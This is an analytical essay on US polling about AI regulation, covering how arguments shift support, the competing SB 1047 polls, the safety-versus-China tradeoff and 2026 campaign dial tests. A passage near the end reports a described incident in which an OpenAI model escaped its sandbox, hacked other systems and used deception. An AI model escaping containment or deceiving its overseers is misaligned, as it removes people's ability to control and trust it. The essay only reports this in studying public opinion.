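Support for testing was almost the same with and without the arguments. If the 2026 poll could stand in for a control group, the effect of the arguments in the 2025 survey would be about one point, well within the margin of error. Opposing arguments may have cancelled each other out, or hardly anyone may have changed their mind. For the weapons treaty, the result depends on which survey is compared with the 2026 poll. Support after the arguments was two points higher than the 2026 figure in 2024 and five points lower in 2025.

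Support for a federal agency was six points lower after the arguments than without them. The opposing arguments may have reduced support, particularly among Republicans, 68% of whom backed the agency in 2024 after the arguments and 79% in 2026 without them. But the public may also have become more supportive of regulation in the two years between the surveys. The question wording differed too. The 2026 question described the agency more briefly, and the short question about the weapons treaty left out the UN inspections.

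The short questions also contained some argument. The one on testing began with a statement that the aim was to make AI programs follow regulations, protect private data and avoid unintended biases, so respondents read a reason to say yes but none to say no. In that sense, the 2026 poll is closer to one-sided exposure than to a control group.

The choice of proposals also limits the comparison. According to the Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026), it chose its 2026 questions because the policies had won support from both parties in earlier surveys that gave respondents briefings and arguments. This selection would have excluded any proposal that lost its majority once people read the case against it. The table can show that these five proposals kept their majorities, but not that support for AI regulation in general would withstand counter-arguments.

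Comparisons with other organizations' polls can make the arguments look more persuasive than they were. The Program for Public Consultation lists its results beside an April 2025 University of Massachusetts Amherst poll, in which 58% of Americans agreed that the government should strictly regulate AI. A few months later, 79% of the Program's respondents favored testing. But the Massachusetts poll let people answer that they neither agreed nor disagreed, and 24% did so, while 17% disagreed. Among those who took a side, about 77% wanted strict regulation. Most of the gap could therefore come from the lack of a neutral option in the Program's survey rather than from the arguments its respondents read.

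## One California bill, polled with different arguments

Everyone in the Maryland surveys read the same arguments, so the results could not show how much support depends on which arguments a pollster chooses. Polls on a single California bill, Senate Bill 1047, give a rough idea. In at least eight polls in 2024, support for the bill ranged from 28% to 78%, depending largely on what the question said.

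State Senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill to prevent catastrophes caused by the most powerful AI models, which cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors every year. Before releasing a model, they would also have had to assess whether it could cause critical harm, such as an attack with a biological weapon. The state's attorney general could have sued companies that broke the rules. The legislature passed the bill by large majorities in late August 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, after a fierce debate over whether it would save lives or crush progress in AI (Brice, 2024, *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*). Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by their size, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. He then convened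 a working group to design a different framework, according to an analysis of a later bill by Wiener (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025, *SB 53*). Newsom signed the later bill in September 2025.

### What each poll told people about the bill

Two groups that backed the bill paid for polls that presented only arguments for it. David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024) reports a May poll commissioned by the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks. The question described a proposal to require companies developing the most powerful AI systems to test them before release. If a test showed that someone could use a system to shut down the power grid or create biological weapons, for example, the company would have to add "reasonable safeguards" or answer to the attorney general. The question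 mentioned no costs or objections, and 77% supported the proposal.

In September, the polling firm YouGov put almost the same text to a national sample, and 78% supported the bill, according to Economic Security Project Action's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024). The better-known figure of 80%, in the title of Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024), comes from the next question, which asked whether Newsom should sign or reject the bill and offered no "not sure" option. Leaving out that option hardly helped the bill, since support was two points higher than on the previous question and opposition was eight points higher.

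The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that campaigns for stricter regulation, included both sides' arguments in its July poll, *SB 1047 Survey* (2024). AIPI told respondents that supporters feared future AI models could help people carry out cyberattacks and develop biological weapons. It also told them that opponents believed the bill would harm innovation, create needless red tape and push companies out of California, and that opponents accused supporters of "fear mongering". That accusation is a brief version of the hype argument, so the question set it against a warning of catastrophic misuse. In the poll, 59% supported the bill and 20% opposed it.

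*California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) gave respondents only the case against the bill. Garrison Lovely reported in The American Prospect that the California Chamber of Commerce, a business group that opposed the bill, sponsored the poll. Respondents were told that the bill would create a new state agency and could make "small startup companies" pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for not carrying out orders from "state bureaucrats". They were also told that some people said such rules could lead companies to leave the state or the country, taking investment and jobs with them. Only 28% supported the bill, and 46% opposed it.

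Finally, AIPI wrote a September poll with Dean Ball, a critic of the bill, and published the results in *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*. The table compares the five polls.

| Sponsor | Dates in 2024 | Sample | Arguments in the question | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm | May 18–22 | 800 likely California voters | For: tests would prevent catastrophe | 77% | – |
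| AIPI | July 9 | 1,000 Californians | Both: catastrophic misuse against fearmongering, red tape and companies leaving | 59% | 20% |
| California Chamber of Commerce | August 9–12 | 1,005 likely California voters | Against: fines on start-ups and companies leaving | 28% | 46% |
| Economic Security Project Action | September 11–13 | 1,136 registered US voters | For: tests would prevent catastrophe | 78% | 12% |
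| AIPI, with Ball | September 13–14 | 1,018 likely California voters | Both: catastrophic misuse against concentration of power and harm to open-source AI | 62% | 25% |

### The question that a supporter and a critic wrote together

Critics had objected to earlier polls showing wide support for the bill, so AIPI's director, Daniel Colson, developed the September questions with Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, who favored AI development and was skeptical of regulating it. A post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, which recounts the bill's history from its supporters' side, calls this an adversarial collaboration, a study designed jointly by people who disagree. If both sides approve the wording before they see any answers, neither can easily blame it for an unwelcome result.

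The main question included the bill's full name, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, and a summary of its provisions. Developers of large AI models would have to implement safety protocols, conduct audits and certify that they were complying. A new state board would regulate the models, and the attorney general could bring civil actions.

The question next gave the opponents' argument that the bill could centralize power within the AI industry, particularly by harming open-source AI, which developers release for others to use and modify. In its wording, opponents considered open-source AI essential for competition, innovation "and even research into making AI systems safer". Supporters argued that people might use future models for cyberattacks or to help develop biological weapons, and that California had to make sure developers took precautions.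 The question ended, "Do you support or oppose this bill?"

The 62% who said they supported it included 68% of Democrats, 58% of independents and 53% of Republicans.

AIPI's announcement does not quote Ball on the result, and his published comments are about the bill itself. The Alexander Hamilton Institute, where he was a board member, quotes him as calling it "a sweeping bill" that was "biting off more than it could chew". On a Lawfare podcast, he praised the bill's idea of making companies' safety plans public. After the veto, in a passage that Astral Codex Ten reproduces, he warned safety campaigners against joining unions and others in a broad movement against AI. But he conceded that this might be their easiest path "given public sentiment about AI", so he evidently did not think the public shared his skepticism of regulation.

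### Why this comes closest to hearing both sides

Respondents in AIPI's July poll also read arguments from both sides, but a group that wanted regulation wrote the opponents' case. Weak arguments sometimes backfired in Chong and Druckman's experiments, so a pollster could raise support for a bill by choosing a weak argument against it. A critic who helps write the question can insist on an argument they would use themselves.

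The results are consistent with this. In July, AIPI also asked people which side's arguments they agreed with most, and 57% chose the supporters' while 16% chose the opponents'. AIPI's *Poll* reports figures of 70% and 16% from a survey of 1,000 California voters on August 4 and 5. When Ball helped write a similar question in September, 54% chose the supporters and 28% the opponents. The opponents' share was 12 points higher than in either earlier poll, about twice the margin of error on the difference.

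Ball's involvement may not be the only reason, because the arguments against the bill had also changed. The new question left out the accusation of fearmongering and included arguments that the bill could concentrate power in the industry, that laws should focus on present harms, and that the national government should deal with long-term risks. People may find these arguments more convincing than the accusation. Opponents had also had more time to campaign.

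The joint poll asked several other questions that divided people between the two sides. The table shows the results in percent.

| Question in the joint poll | Supporters' side | Opponents' side |
|---|---|---|
| Support or oppose the bill | 62 | 25 |
| Which side's arguments do you agree with more? | 54 | 28 |
| Which worries you more: malicious use of AI, or power concentrated in Big Tech? | 54 | 31 |
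| Which side do you agree with, given who supports and opposes the bill? | 48 | 33 |
| Should California lead if Congress does not act, or leave AI to the federal government? | 47 | 34 |

Supporters led by 37 points on the first question, but by only 13 to 26 points on the others. They led by 15 points on the question that named well-known supporters and opponents. In that question, critics argued that vague and burdensome rules would stifle innovation and hurt start-ups, which is closer to the Chamber of Commerce's argument. A fuller case against the bill may have won some people over, but as in the Maryland surveys, people can find the critics' arguments convincing and still want safety tests.

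Naming famous supporters and critics also nearly eliminated the difference between the parties. Half of Democrats and 47% of Republicans sided with the bill's supporters, although Democrats had been 15 points more likely to say they supported the bill. Voters who normally follow their party's leaders would have had trouble telling which side those leaders were on, because the critics included two prominent Democrats, Nancy Pelosi and London Breed, while the supporters included Elon Musk.

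Even this poll only approximates an experiment that shows people both sides, and it had no control group. Each side's argument was a sentence or two long, and neither side responded to the other's. The opponents did not deny that AI could help someone build a biological weapon, and the supporters did not explain what the bill would do to open-source developers. The warning covered people misusing AI but did not mention AI escaping human control or causing extinction.

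### How much the arguments could explain

Support for the bill was 34 points lower in the Chamber of Commerce's poll than in the joint poll, and opposition was 21 points higher, which turned a 37-point lead into an 18-point deficit. If the wording caused most of that difference, a one-sided case against the bill could turn apparent public support into apparent opposition.

By contrast, a clear majority (62%) supported the bill in the joint poll, where respondents heard both sides. That is close to the 59% and 65% in AIPI's earlier polls but well below the 77% and 78% in the polls that gave only the case for the bill. The opponents' arguments may therefore have reduced support for the bill somewhat, even when the supporters' case appeared beside them.

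These figures allow a rough test of whether people average opposing arguments. If they do, support among people who hear both sides should be about 53%, halfway between 77% and 28%, whatever the level of support in the control group. The polls that presented both sides found 59% and 62% support, so the arguments for the bill seem to have had somewhat more influence than averaging predicts.

Part of the gap could come from the answer options, because the Chamber's poll offered "neutral" and 26% chose it. Among respondents who took a side, support was 38% in the Chamber's poll and 87% in the national YouGov poll, with a midpoint of 62%. Support was 71% in the joint poll and 75% in AIPI's July poll, so the two-sided results are still above the midpoint.

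Testing whether the effects add up would require a baseline, the share of people who support the bill without reading any argument. Given the figures of 77%, 28% and 62%, the effects would add up exactly if the baseline were 43% and cancel out if it were 62%. Both remain possible because none of the five polls in the first table asked about the bill in neutral terms.

### An argument against the bill, or a description of another one

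The comparison also works only if everyone was judging the same proposal, which is doubtful. The Chamber's question left out the safety tests and the catastrophes they were supposed to prevent. The Chamber also told respondents that small start-ups could face huge fines, although the bill covered only developers who spent over $100 million on training a model. According to The American Prospect, that threshold was higher than the estimated cost of any model known at the time. Someone who opposed fining small start-ups might still have supported regulating the largest AI companies.

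Wiener called it "the most over the top, manipulative push poll question I've ever seen". A push poll tries to change opinions under the guise of measuring them. The Chamber replied that its question came directly from language in the bill and highlighted the financial penalties. Both sides' polls were selective. The questions that produced 77% and 78% support did not mention audits, possible effects on innovation or anything else that might put people off.

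The Chamber's respondents had also just read that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million new jobs within five years, and 80% of them had said it was at least somewhat important for the state to lead the industry. The question about the bill then described it as a threat to that lead. Rosenblatt's summary says that voters "express great concern" that bills like this would harm innovation and jobs, but none of the five published questions asked whether they were concerned, and the claim about jobs came from the wording of the question.

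In the national YouGov poll, support for the bill fell after people learned one more fact about it. At first, 80% said that Newsom should sign it. YouGov then told the same people that the bill would also create a publicly owned computing center for companies and researchers. Support dropped to 72% overall, and from 71% to 59% among Republicans, according to Economic Security Project Action. The poll gave no arguments against the bill between the two questions. The computing center was the sponsor's own idea, according to Astral Codex Ten, so mentioning it was hardly an attempt to make the bill unpopular.

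Both AIPI's July question and the Chamber's August question included the argument that companies would leave California. The bill led by 39 points in July, when the question also gave the supporters' case, and trailed by 18 in August, when it did not. This fits the idea that a counter-message is much less persuasive when people also read the warning it is meant to rebut. But the August question added arguments about fines and bureaucrats, so the missing warning cannot account for the whole change.

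### Differences in samples, dates and sponsors

Nobody randomly assigned voters to these polls, so something other than the wording could have produced the spread in results. But some pairs of polls are similar enough to check the most obvious other explanations.

The sample seems to have mattered little. The May poll of likely California voters and the September poll of registered voters nationwide used almost the same question, and their results differed by one point. The two polls also differed in pollster and date, so sample, pollster and date all had little effect unless their effects offset each other.

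Timing cannot easily explain the Chamber's result either. AIPI's August poll, which found 65% in favor and 25% against, ended only four days before the Chamber's began. Wiener did not make his major amendments until August 15, so both polls were about the same version of the bill. Support is unlikely to have fallen by 37 points in a week and then recovered by September.

The influence of sponsorship is harder to rule out, because sponsors choose the wording. USC's *State poll* (2024) was run by the University of Southern California and two other California universities, which had no evident stake in the bill. It surveyed 1,685 likely California voters between September 12 and 25 and found 57% in favor of the bill and 15% against. This 42-point lead is slightly larger than the 37-point lead in the joint poll, which suggests that AIPI's involvement did not inflate support there. The announcement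 of the USC poll describes the bill as requiring safety measures but does not specify whether respondents also read arguments, so they cannot serve as a control group.

Support in AIPI's own polls rose from 59% in July to 65% in early August and 70% later that month, then stood at 62% in the joint poll. Sampling error, news coverage or small changes in wording could all have contributed to these shifts. Differences of about ten points between the polls are therefore weak evidence of the arguments' effect, but the Chamber's figure is about 30 points or more below all the others.

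### Opinions that were easy to change

Many people did not have strong opinions about the bill, which may be why wording mattered so much. In AIPI's July poll, 59% supported it, but only 47% of the same people said their state legislators should vote for it. The share who were not sure rose from 22% to 38% between the two questions, while opposition did not increase. When asked how a legislator's support for the bill would affect their own vote, 38% said it would make them more likely to vote for that legislator, and 47% said it would make no difference.

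The July poll alone cannot show how much the opponents' campaign affected support for the bill, because support might have been higher without the campaign. Most people may also not have heard the opponents' case before the pollster summarized it for them. Yet in Future of Life Institute's *Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI* (2024), the institute's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, said the poll confirmed how little effect the campaign had had.

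Answers about who should regulate AI also varied with the question. In the Chamber's poll, 51% said the federal level was best for AI safety policy and 25% preferred the state level. In the joint poll, 47% wanted California to take the lead if Congress did not act, and 34% wanted to leave the matter to the federal government. Each side could quote the result that suited it, but a voter could consistently give both answers by preferring a national law and accepting a state law if Congress failed to pass one.

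None of the published questions mentioned China, though AIPI did ask about it in a June 2026 survey. The Chamber's warning that companies might leave the country came closest to the race argument.

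## Choosing between safety rules and the lead over China

Several pollsters have asked Americans whether they would accept strict rules on AI even if the rules slowed development or let China get ahead. Most people chose the rules, usually by a wide margin. But few of these questions mentioned China, and the majority for safety shrank or disappeared in some where choosing safety meant giving up American leadership.

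### Polls that put a price on safety rules

In March 2025, the polling firm Change Research asked 2,299 registered voters to choose between two positions on AI. Its report, *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation*, found that 62% wanted "strict rules to make AI safe and fair", even if that slowed innovation, while 20% preferred fewer rules to promote innovation and competitiveness, even if that increased the risks. Majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans all chose strict rules.

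In April 2026, the firm asked 2,702 registered voters whether they preferred stricter rules on AI even if the United States might cede its lead to China. Swartz reported in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority still did. More Republicans favored regulation than opposed it, a weaker result than the Republican majority of March 2025. But the earlier survey had asked about slower innovation rather than a lost lead, so the two surveys cannot show whether Republicans had changed their minds.

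Gallup found an even larger majority in a 2025 survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that promotes American competitiveness in technology. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports that 80% said the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9% wanted to develop AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules. The tradeoff in the question was slower development, not losing to China. The question also combined AI safety with data security, so someone who worried only about hackers stealing medical records could have been among the 80%.

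In a December 2025 Fox News poll, about eight in ten registered voters favored a careful approach to AI development to manage potential risks, while two in ten preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). In May 2026, Fox News left out China and asked whether regulation should give priority to protecting the public or promoting innovation. Protecting the public was chosen by 80% and promoting innovation by 19% (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). The questions differed in other ways, but the similar results give no sign that a brief mention of China reduces support for safety by much.

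### Wanting both

In the Gallup survey, 79% also said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Since 80% chose safety rules, at least 59% of respondents must have wanted both. Change Research found in March 2025 that 65% of voters, including 53% of Democrats and 80% of Republicans, considered keeping the lead over China a worthwhile goal. Many people who chose safety in these polls also cared about the lead, and ranked it second only because they had to rank the two.

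RAND asked 2,000 American adults in the spring of 2025 to rate the importance of US leadership in AI from 0 to 10. At least 6 was the rating given by 72%, and 37% gave it 10. RAND concluded that the public's answer to whether AI was a must-win contest was "a resounding yes". But respondents didn't have to give anything up for that lead. In the same survey, support was even stronger for monitoring and overseeing the most capable AI systems, which 78% rated at least 6 and 48% rated 10 (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026, *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*). At least half of the respondents therefore rated both goals 6 or higher. In 2018, Zhang and Dafoe had found similar support for both military investment and cooperation with China.

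The public's commitment to winning looks weaker in a more recent survey of 3,488 adults. In June 2026, 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI, 34% said somewhat important, and 22% said not too important or not at all important, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose one of the top two answers (54% compared with 34%), as were people aged 65 and over compared with those under 30 (56% compared with 26%).

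In March 2026, *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) described a poll for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organizations that wants limits on AI. More people supported guardrails than thought it important for America to lead China in technology. Because these were separate questions, the result does not mean that people would give up the lead to get guardrails. A person could support both and still choose the lead if the two conflicted.

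### What AIPI's questions said about China

The pro-regulation AI Policy Institute (AIPI) surveyed 1,007 likely voters nationwide on June 10 and 11, 2026. AIPI's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) says the central questions presented regulation "with the counterargument attached", but the full wording in AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026) does not always support that description. In the table, the first percentage shows support for the safety measure, and the second shows support for the alternative or opposition to the measure.

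| Question | Result | What it said about China or competition |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78–8 | Nothing |
| Bill requiring safety tests | 71–13 | Tests would stop adversaries from exploiting unsafe American technology |
| Focus on safety review or on AI opportunity | 69–19 | Some leaders want to "stay ahead of foreign competitors" |
| Formal review, as for new drugs, or light-touch oversight | 68–20 | Too much regulation could slow American innovation |
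| Required or voluntary review | 65–22 | Nothing |
| Government-led or company-led standards | 62–24 | Nothing |
| Government testing for national security risks | 59–23 | Tests could slow American AI development |
| Safety standards shared with other countries | 55–26 | China would continue developing AI without restrictions |

The 78–8 result is weak evidence of how safety rules fare against the race argument. The option of mandatory standards included a warning, since it mentioned preventing AI from evading human control or helping someone create biological weapons. The option of no regulation made users responsible for any illegal activity but gave no reason to want such a policy.

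The question about choosing between safety review and AI opportunity came closer to setting safety against the race with China, because its introduction mentioned foreign competitors. But respondents were not told that reviewing models would let those competitors catch up, so they could favor review without thinking the country would lose anything. They also read a list of dangers that review might catch, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and nuclear attacks.

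Only the question about shared international standards used China as an argument against a safety measure. Supporters argued that cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control "don't stop at national borders". Opponents argued that international agreements could slow American progress while China carried on without restrictions. This question comes closer than any other poll discussed here to testing a catastrophe warning directly against the race argument, and respondents favored the supporters' side by 29 points.

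That lead was the smallest in the table, and Republicans supported shared standards by only 49% to 33%. The mention of China may have reduced support, but the question also covered a different subject from the others, and some people who want strict American rules may not want to negotiate them with other countries. The opponents also argued that agreements would give foreign governments influence over US companies, which is a different objection from losing a race. Every respondent read the argument about China, so there is no control group to show its effect.

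The bill requiring safety tests shows that supporters of regulation can also appeal to national rivalry. It polled 12 points better than the similar proposal for national security testing. The argument about adversaries may have helped, but so may describing the proposal as a bill before Congress.

### How the alternative changes the answer

AIPI also asked about data centers, and the answers depended heavily on the alternative offered. When respondents chose between banning new data centers in their community and allowing them with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose the ban and 21% chose to allow them. When the second option was to allow data centers with guardrails on their AI systems, 38% chose the ban and 47% chose to allow them.

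The wording of the ban was identical in both questions, so the 19-point drop comes from the change in the alternative. Some people evidently liked regulated data centers best, a ban second and unregulated data centers least, so they chose the ban in the first question but not in the second. The guardrails also included job protections such as worker retraining, so concern about safety may not explain the whole drop.

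The alternative offered mattered even more when AIPI asked about temporarily banning AI systems more powerful than existing ones. Respondents preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. Supporters and opponents of a ban could each quote one of these results as evidence that most Americans agree with them.

The same problem affects choices between safety and the lead over China. The alternative to safety is often extreme, such as developing AI as quickly as possible with fewer safeguards. Some people who reject that might accept fast development with a few basic tests, or might prefer to protect the lead in some other way. In AIPI's survey, 64% supported restricting exports of AI technology to China, Russia and other adversaries, which is compatible with strict rules at home.

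An early 2026 survey of 2,036 Americans, described in Fathom's *AI Governance*, suggests that a more moderate alternative can divide people who agree on the goal. 90% rated child safety as a very important part of a good future with AI, but respondents split over whether to require verification before a product's launch or allow faster deployment with ongoing monitoring. People who preferred monitoring still cared about children and could see it as another way to protect them.

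### Where the race argument gains ground

Safety no longer won a majority among some Republicans when a poll stated the downside of each choice. In May 2026, POLITICO's *Poll: Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda* reported how Trump voters chose between making AI safe and well regulated, even if China developed it faster, and developing AI as quickly as possible to beat China, even if that meant fewer safeguards. Those who identified as MAGA split evenly, 42% to 42%, while 54% of Trump's other voters chose safety.

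Yet only 13% of all Trump voters wanted the government to stay out of regulating AI and let the market decide. About three in four wanted either strict regulation or broad principles for companies to work out. Trump voters were evidently more willing to give up some safeguards to beat China than to give up regulation altogether. Dean Ball, the critic of SB 1047 who later became the lead author of Trump's AI Action Plan, told POLITICO that Republican voters "by and large are not buying" the idea that no regulation is best.

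A survey by Fathom, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, found that some costs matter much more to people than others. Fathom first asked how important various principles were, then asked again with a cost attached. Support for accountability held at 87% even if it created liability risks for companies, and support for trust and verification held at 86% even if verification slowed innovation. But support for international cooperation fell from 47% to 34% if the United States had to cede control, according to Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds*.

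Cooperation was much less popular than slowing down, even when no drawback was stated. In the survey, 83% supported slowing the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could match people across most kinds of work, until researchers understood the risks better. When asked to choose between international coordination on AGI and full US control, 49% chose coordination and 41% chose control. Republicans were the only group to favor control. Fathom concluded that governance "loses ground" when it conflicts with American dominance.

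This is good evidence that Americans are reluctant to give up national control, but only indirect evidence for the race argument. Someone may not want foreign officials making decisions about American technology even if no rival is close behind. A law passed by Congress would not require the United States to give up control. Fathom reported no question that asked people to choose between domestic safety rules and the lead over China, so its findings do not contradict Change Research's.

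Sargent and colleagues examined how worry about China relates to trust in institutions, asking whom people would trust most "to manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. The most common answer was "none of the above". Among people who chose a specific option, more than half picked either a multinational or a public-private partnership.

For each extra point of concern about Chinese leadership, on a scale from 0 to 10, the odds of choosing the US government over "none of the above" rose by about 14%, and the odds of choosing private firms rose by about 11%. Concern about China was not significantly related to choosing a multinational partnership, but the odds of choosing one rose by about 23% for each extra point of importance people gave to oversight. These estimates hold age, income and sex constant.

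These are correlations, so they do not show what would happen if a race message made people more worried about China. They suggest that such a message might change whom people want in charge of AI without reducing their desire for oversight. That would hurt campaigners for a treaty more than campaigners for a federal law. Sargent and colleagues counted "none of the above" as having no opinion, but some people may have chosen it because they distrusted every institution listed.

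### Polls from supporters of faster development

The strongest evidence that the race argument changes opinions comes from a poll for a conservative group, America's New Majority Project. *Rapid Development of AI Technology & the Chinese Threat* (2024) reports the survey of 2,000 registered voters, run in May 2024 with Gingrich360, the company of former House Speaker Newt Gingrich. The survey asked each voter the same question before and after mentioning China.

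At first, 66% preferred policies that "put limits on" AI development and 19% preferred letting Americans develop AI as quickly as possible. Respondents then read that if the United States slowed down, China and its Communist Party could take the world lead in AI. Asked which was the greater risk to the safety of Americans, 43% chose China taking the lead and 36% chose rapid development in the United States. In a question about trust, 74% had no trust in the Chinese Communist Party to comply with agreements to limit AI. The table shows the percentage who gave each answer to the original question before and after they read the argument and answered these two questions.

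| Group | Limits: before | Limits: after | As quickly as possible: before | As quickly as possible: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All voters | 66 | 50 | 19 | 33 |
| Republicans | 66 | 50 | 19 | 35 |
| Democrats | 64 | 50 | 24 | 36 |
| Independents | 67 | 51 | 14 | 26 |
| Baby boomers and older | 73 | 52 | 14 | 30 |
| Gen Z | 55 | 53 | 34 | 35 |

Support for limits fell by 16 points, far more than sampling error could explain, and its lead shrank from 47 points to 17. Democrats shifted almost as much as Republicans. Gen Z, the youngest voters, hardly changed. Only 23% of them considered China taking the lead the greater risk, compared with 49% of baby boomers and older voters. This fits the idea that the race argument works mainly on people who already fear China, but the Gen Z group was small, probably fewer than 300 people.

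The drop from people's own earlier answers approximates C, the effect of the race argument alone. Without a control group that answered twice and read nothing about China, it is unclear how much of the drop the argument caused. Asking a question again right after raising a threat suggests to people that they should reconsider. But some may have repeated their first answer to seem consistent, which would make the argument look weaker than it was.

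The respondents also read no warning about what rapid development might do, so the survey tested the race argument almost unopposed. Even then, half of voters wanted limits. The sponsor's summary says that the threat from China can "soften support for restrictions" but that rapid development is "still a minority position". It also says that 14% of Americans changed their opinion in favor of rapid development, but this is the net change, so more may have switched in one direction or the other.

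The argument may have had more effect than Zhang and Dafoe's nationalism article because respondents to the New Majority survey gave their opinions before it mentioned the rivalry with China.

The *National Tracking Poll* (2025), commissioned by TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, surveyed 1,978 registered voters in November 2025. It found that 69% were concerned that adversaries like China could be winning the AI race. Respondents were also asked twice whether they preferred a single national policy on AI development or separate policies in the 50 states. Support for a national policy was 71% the first time and 75% the second.

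Between the two questions, respondents read a long series of statements that mostly favored a national policy, including several claims that conflicting state laws could weaken the United States against China or other rivals. The only opposing argument was one sentence saying that federal regulation was too slow and that states should lead. A gain of four points is small after such one-sided arguments, though support was already high.

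More importantly, neither option was a choice for or against safety rules. A voter who wanted Congress to impose strict testing on every AI company would choose a national policy, and so would one who wanted Congress to block state laws and replace them with almost nothing. The 75% figure therefore cannot show that fear of China reduces support for regulation. In AIPI's survey, only 16% said states should not be allowed to regulate AI, while 50% would let them do so until Congress passed a law. Someone in that 50% could still prefer a national policy.

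Supporters of regulation have also asked slanted questions. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that favors AI safeguards, asked Republican voters how the federal government should approach risky AI systems. In its poll (ARI, 2026), 50% chose a safety review like the one for new medicines, 41% chose government approval before release and 9% chose "neither". The poll did not offer voluntary testing as an option. ARI also invoked China, telling respondents that Trump could "force them to agree to American rules" on AI.

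### What people think they are giving up

A question about ceding America's lead assumes that America has one, and many people doubt it. In June 2026, 36% of Americans told Pew Research Center that China was more advanced in developing AI, while only 12% said the United States was. Another 18% considered the two about equal, and 33% were unsure. Someone who thinks China is already ahead might see no lead for strict rules to put at risk, or might see such rules as more dangerous because the United States would fall further behind.

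TechNet had found nearly the reverse in November 2025, when 48% said the United States was leading the race and 25% said China was. Opinion may have changed in those seven months, but the questions also differed. TechNet asked about both developing and using AI and did not offer a tie as an answer. People's views on who is ahead may depend on the question almost as much as their views on regulation do.

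Some respondents may choose strict rules because safety matters more to them than beating China, and others because they don't believe that safety tests would let China win. Both groups would give the same answer to a forced-choice question. The difference matters in a campaign because a vivid advertisement about China might persuade the second group that the threat is real, while the first group has already accepted that China might win.

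People who say in a survey that they would accept falling behind China for the sake of safety may respond differently to an actual policy. "Falling behind China" could mean that American companies release a model three months later, or that China gains a lasting military advantage. Pollsters could measure how much the length of a delay matters by telling one randomly chosen group that safety tests would delay American models by one month, a second group six months and a third two years, then asking each group whether it still supported the tests.

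## Campaign message tests and the advertising contest of 2026

Forced-choice polls show which side people take, but a campaign also needs to know which wording to use in its ads. Consultants usually find out by testing scripts and slogans on an audience. In 2026, groups on both sides of the argument over AI regulation spent tens of millions of dollars on the US midterm elections, though many of their ads did not mention AI.

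### Dial tests with conservatives and liberals

In a dial test, people turn a dial or move a slider on a screen as they listen to a message, to show how they feel about it. The researcher gets a moment-by-moment record of which phrases people liked and can then ask the group why. The research firm Engagious has run its dial tests online since 2020, so one group can include people from different parts of the country.

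Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of tests on AI risk, held on July 28 and 29 and August 13 and 20, 2026. The participants were conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Engagious tested a script in favor of safety rules and a "techno-optimistic" script against them.

The safety script started with problems that people already worried about, such as job losses, data centers and harm to children. It went on to warn that people could use AI to cause a catastrophe or gain control over others, and that AI itself could threaten humanity. It then proposed six policies:

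- The Department of Energy would test AI systems for risks.
- AI companies would have to report worrying incidents.
- Companies would need a "kill switch" to turn off AI in a crisis.
- The United States would tighten export controls on AI chips.
- States could pass AI safety laws if Congress did nothing.
- Citizens would have more say over data centers.

In the July round, the script said people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

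Before the August round, more details came out about an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data online. According to Engagious, an OpenAI model had escaped its "sandbox", the closed environment meant to contain it, then hacked others and used deception. Engagious replaced the three executives in the script with this story. Most participants had not heard about the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reported a "sizable persuasive effect" and said people no longer dismissed future dangers as fearmongering.

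This suggests that a catastrophe warning is more convincing when it starts from something that has already happened. But Engagious made other changes to the script that could also have helped. In the August version, it openly acknowledged that the dangers sounded like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanizing.

It is also unclear whether the better warning increased support for regulation. Even in July, participants supported the six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The Hugging Face story made the danger more believable, but there may have been little opposition left to overcome.

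Participants were much less impressed by the optimistic script. They doubted its claims of rapid progress in health, life expectancy, food production and the economy. They also did not believe that AI would solve the problem of its own energy consumption or be an "infinitely patient tutor" for children.

The race argument came up among conservative men, some of whom worried that nothing would restrain China if the United States regulated itself. Most of these men supported a binding international agreement. Because they feared that China would carry on regardless, they wanted the rules to include it. People can't give that answer if they are asked to choose between safety and the lead over China.

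Conservatives also preferred specific measures to "more regulation" because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals feared that companies would ignore the rules or that the government would enforce them incompetently.

Engagious did not say who commissioned the tests, how many people took part or what the dial scores were. It called the optimistic script the "opposition" script, so the client probably wanted regulation. A committed opponent of regulation might have written a stronger script, as Dean Ball's contribution to the joint poll on SB 1047 suggests.

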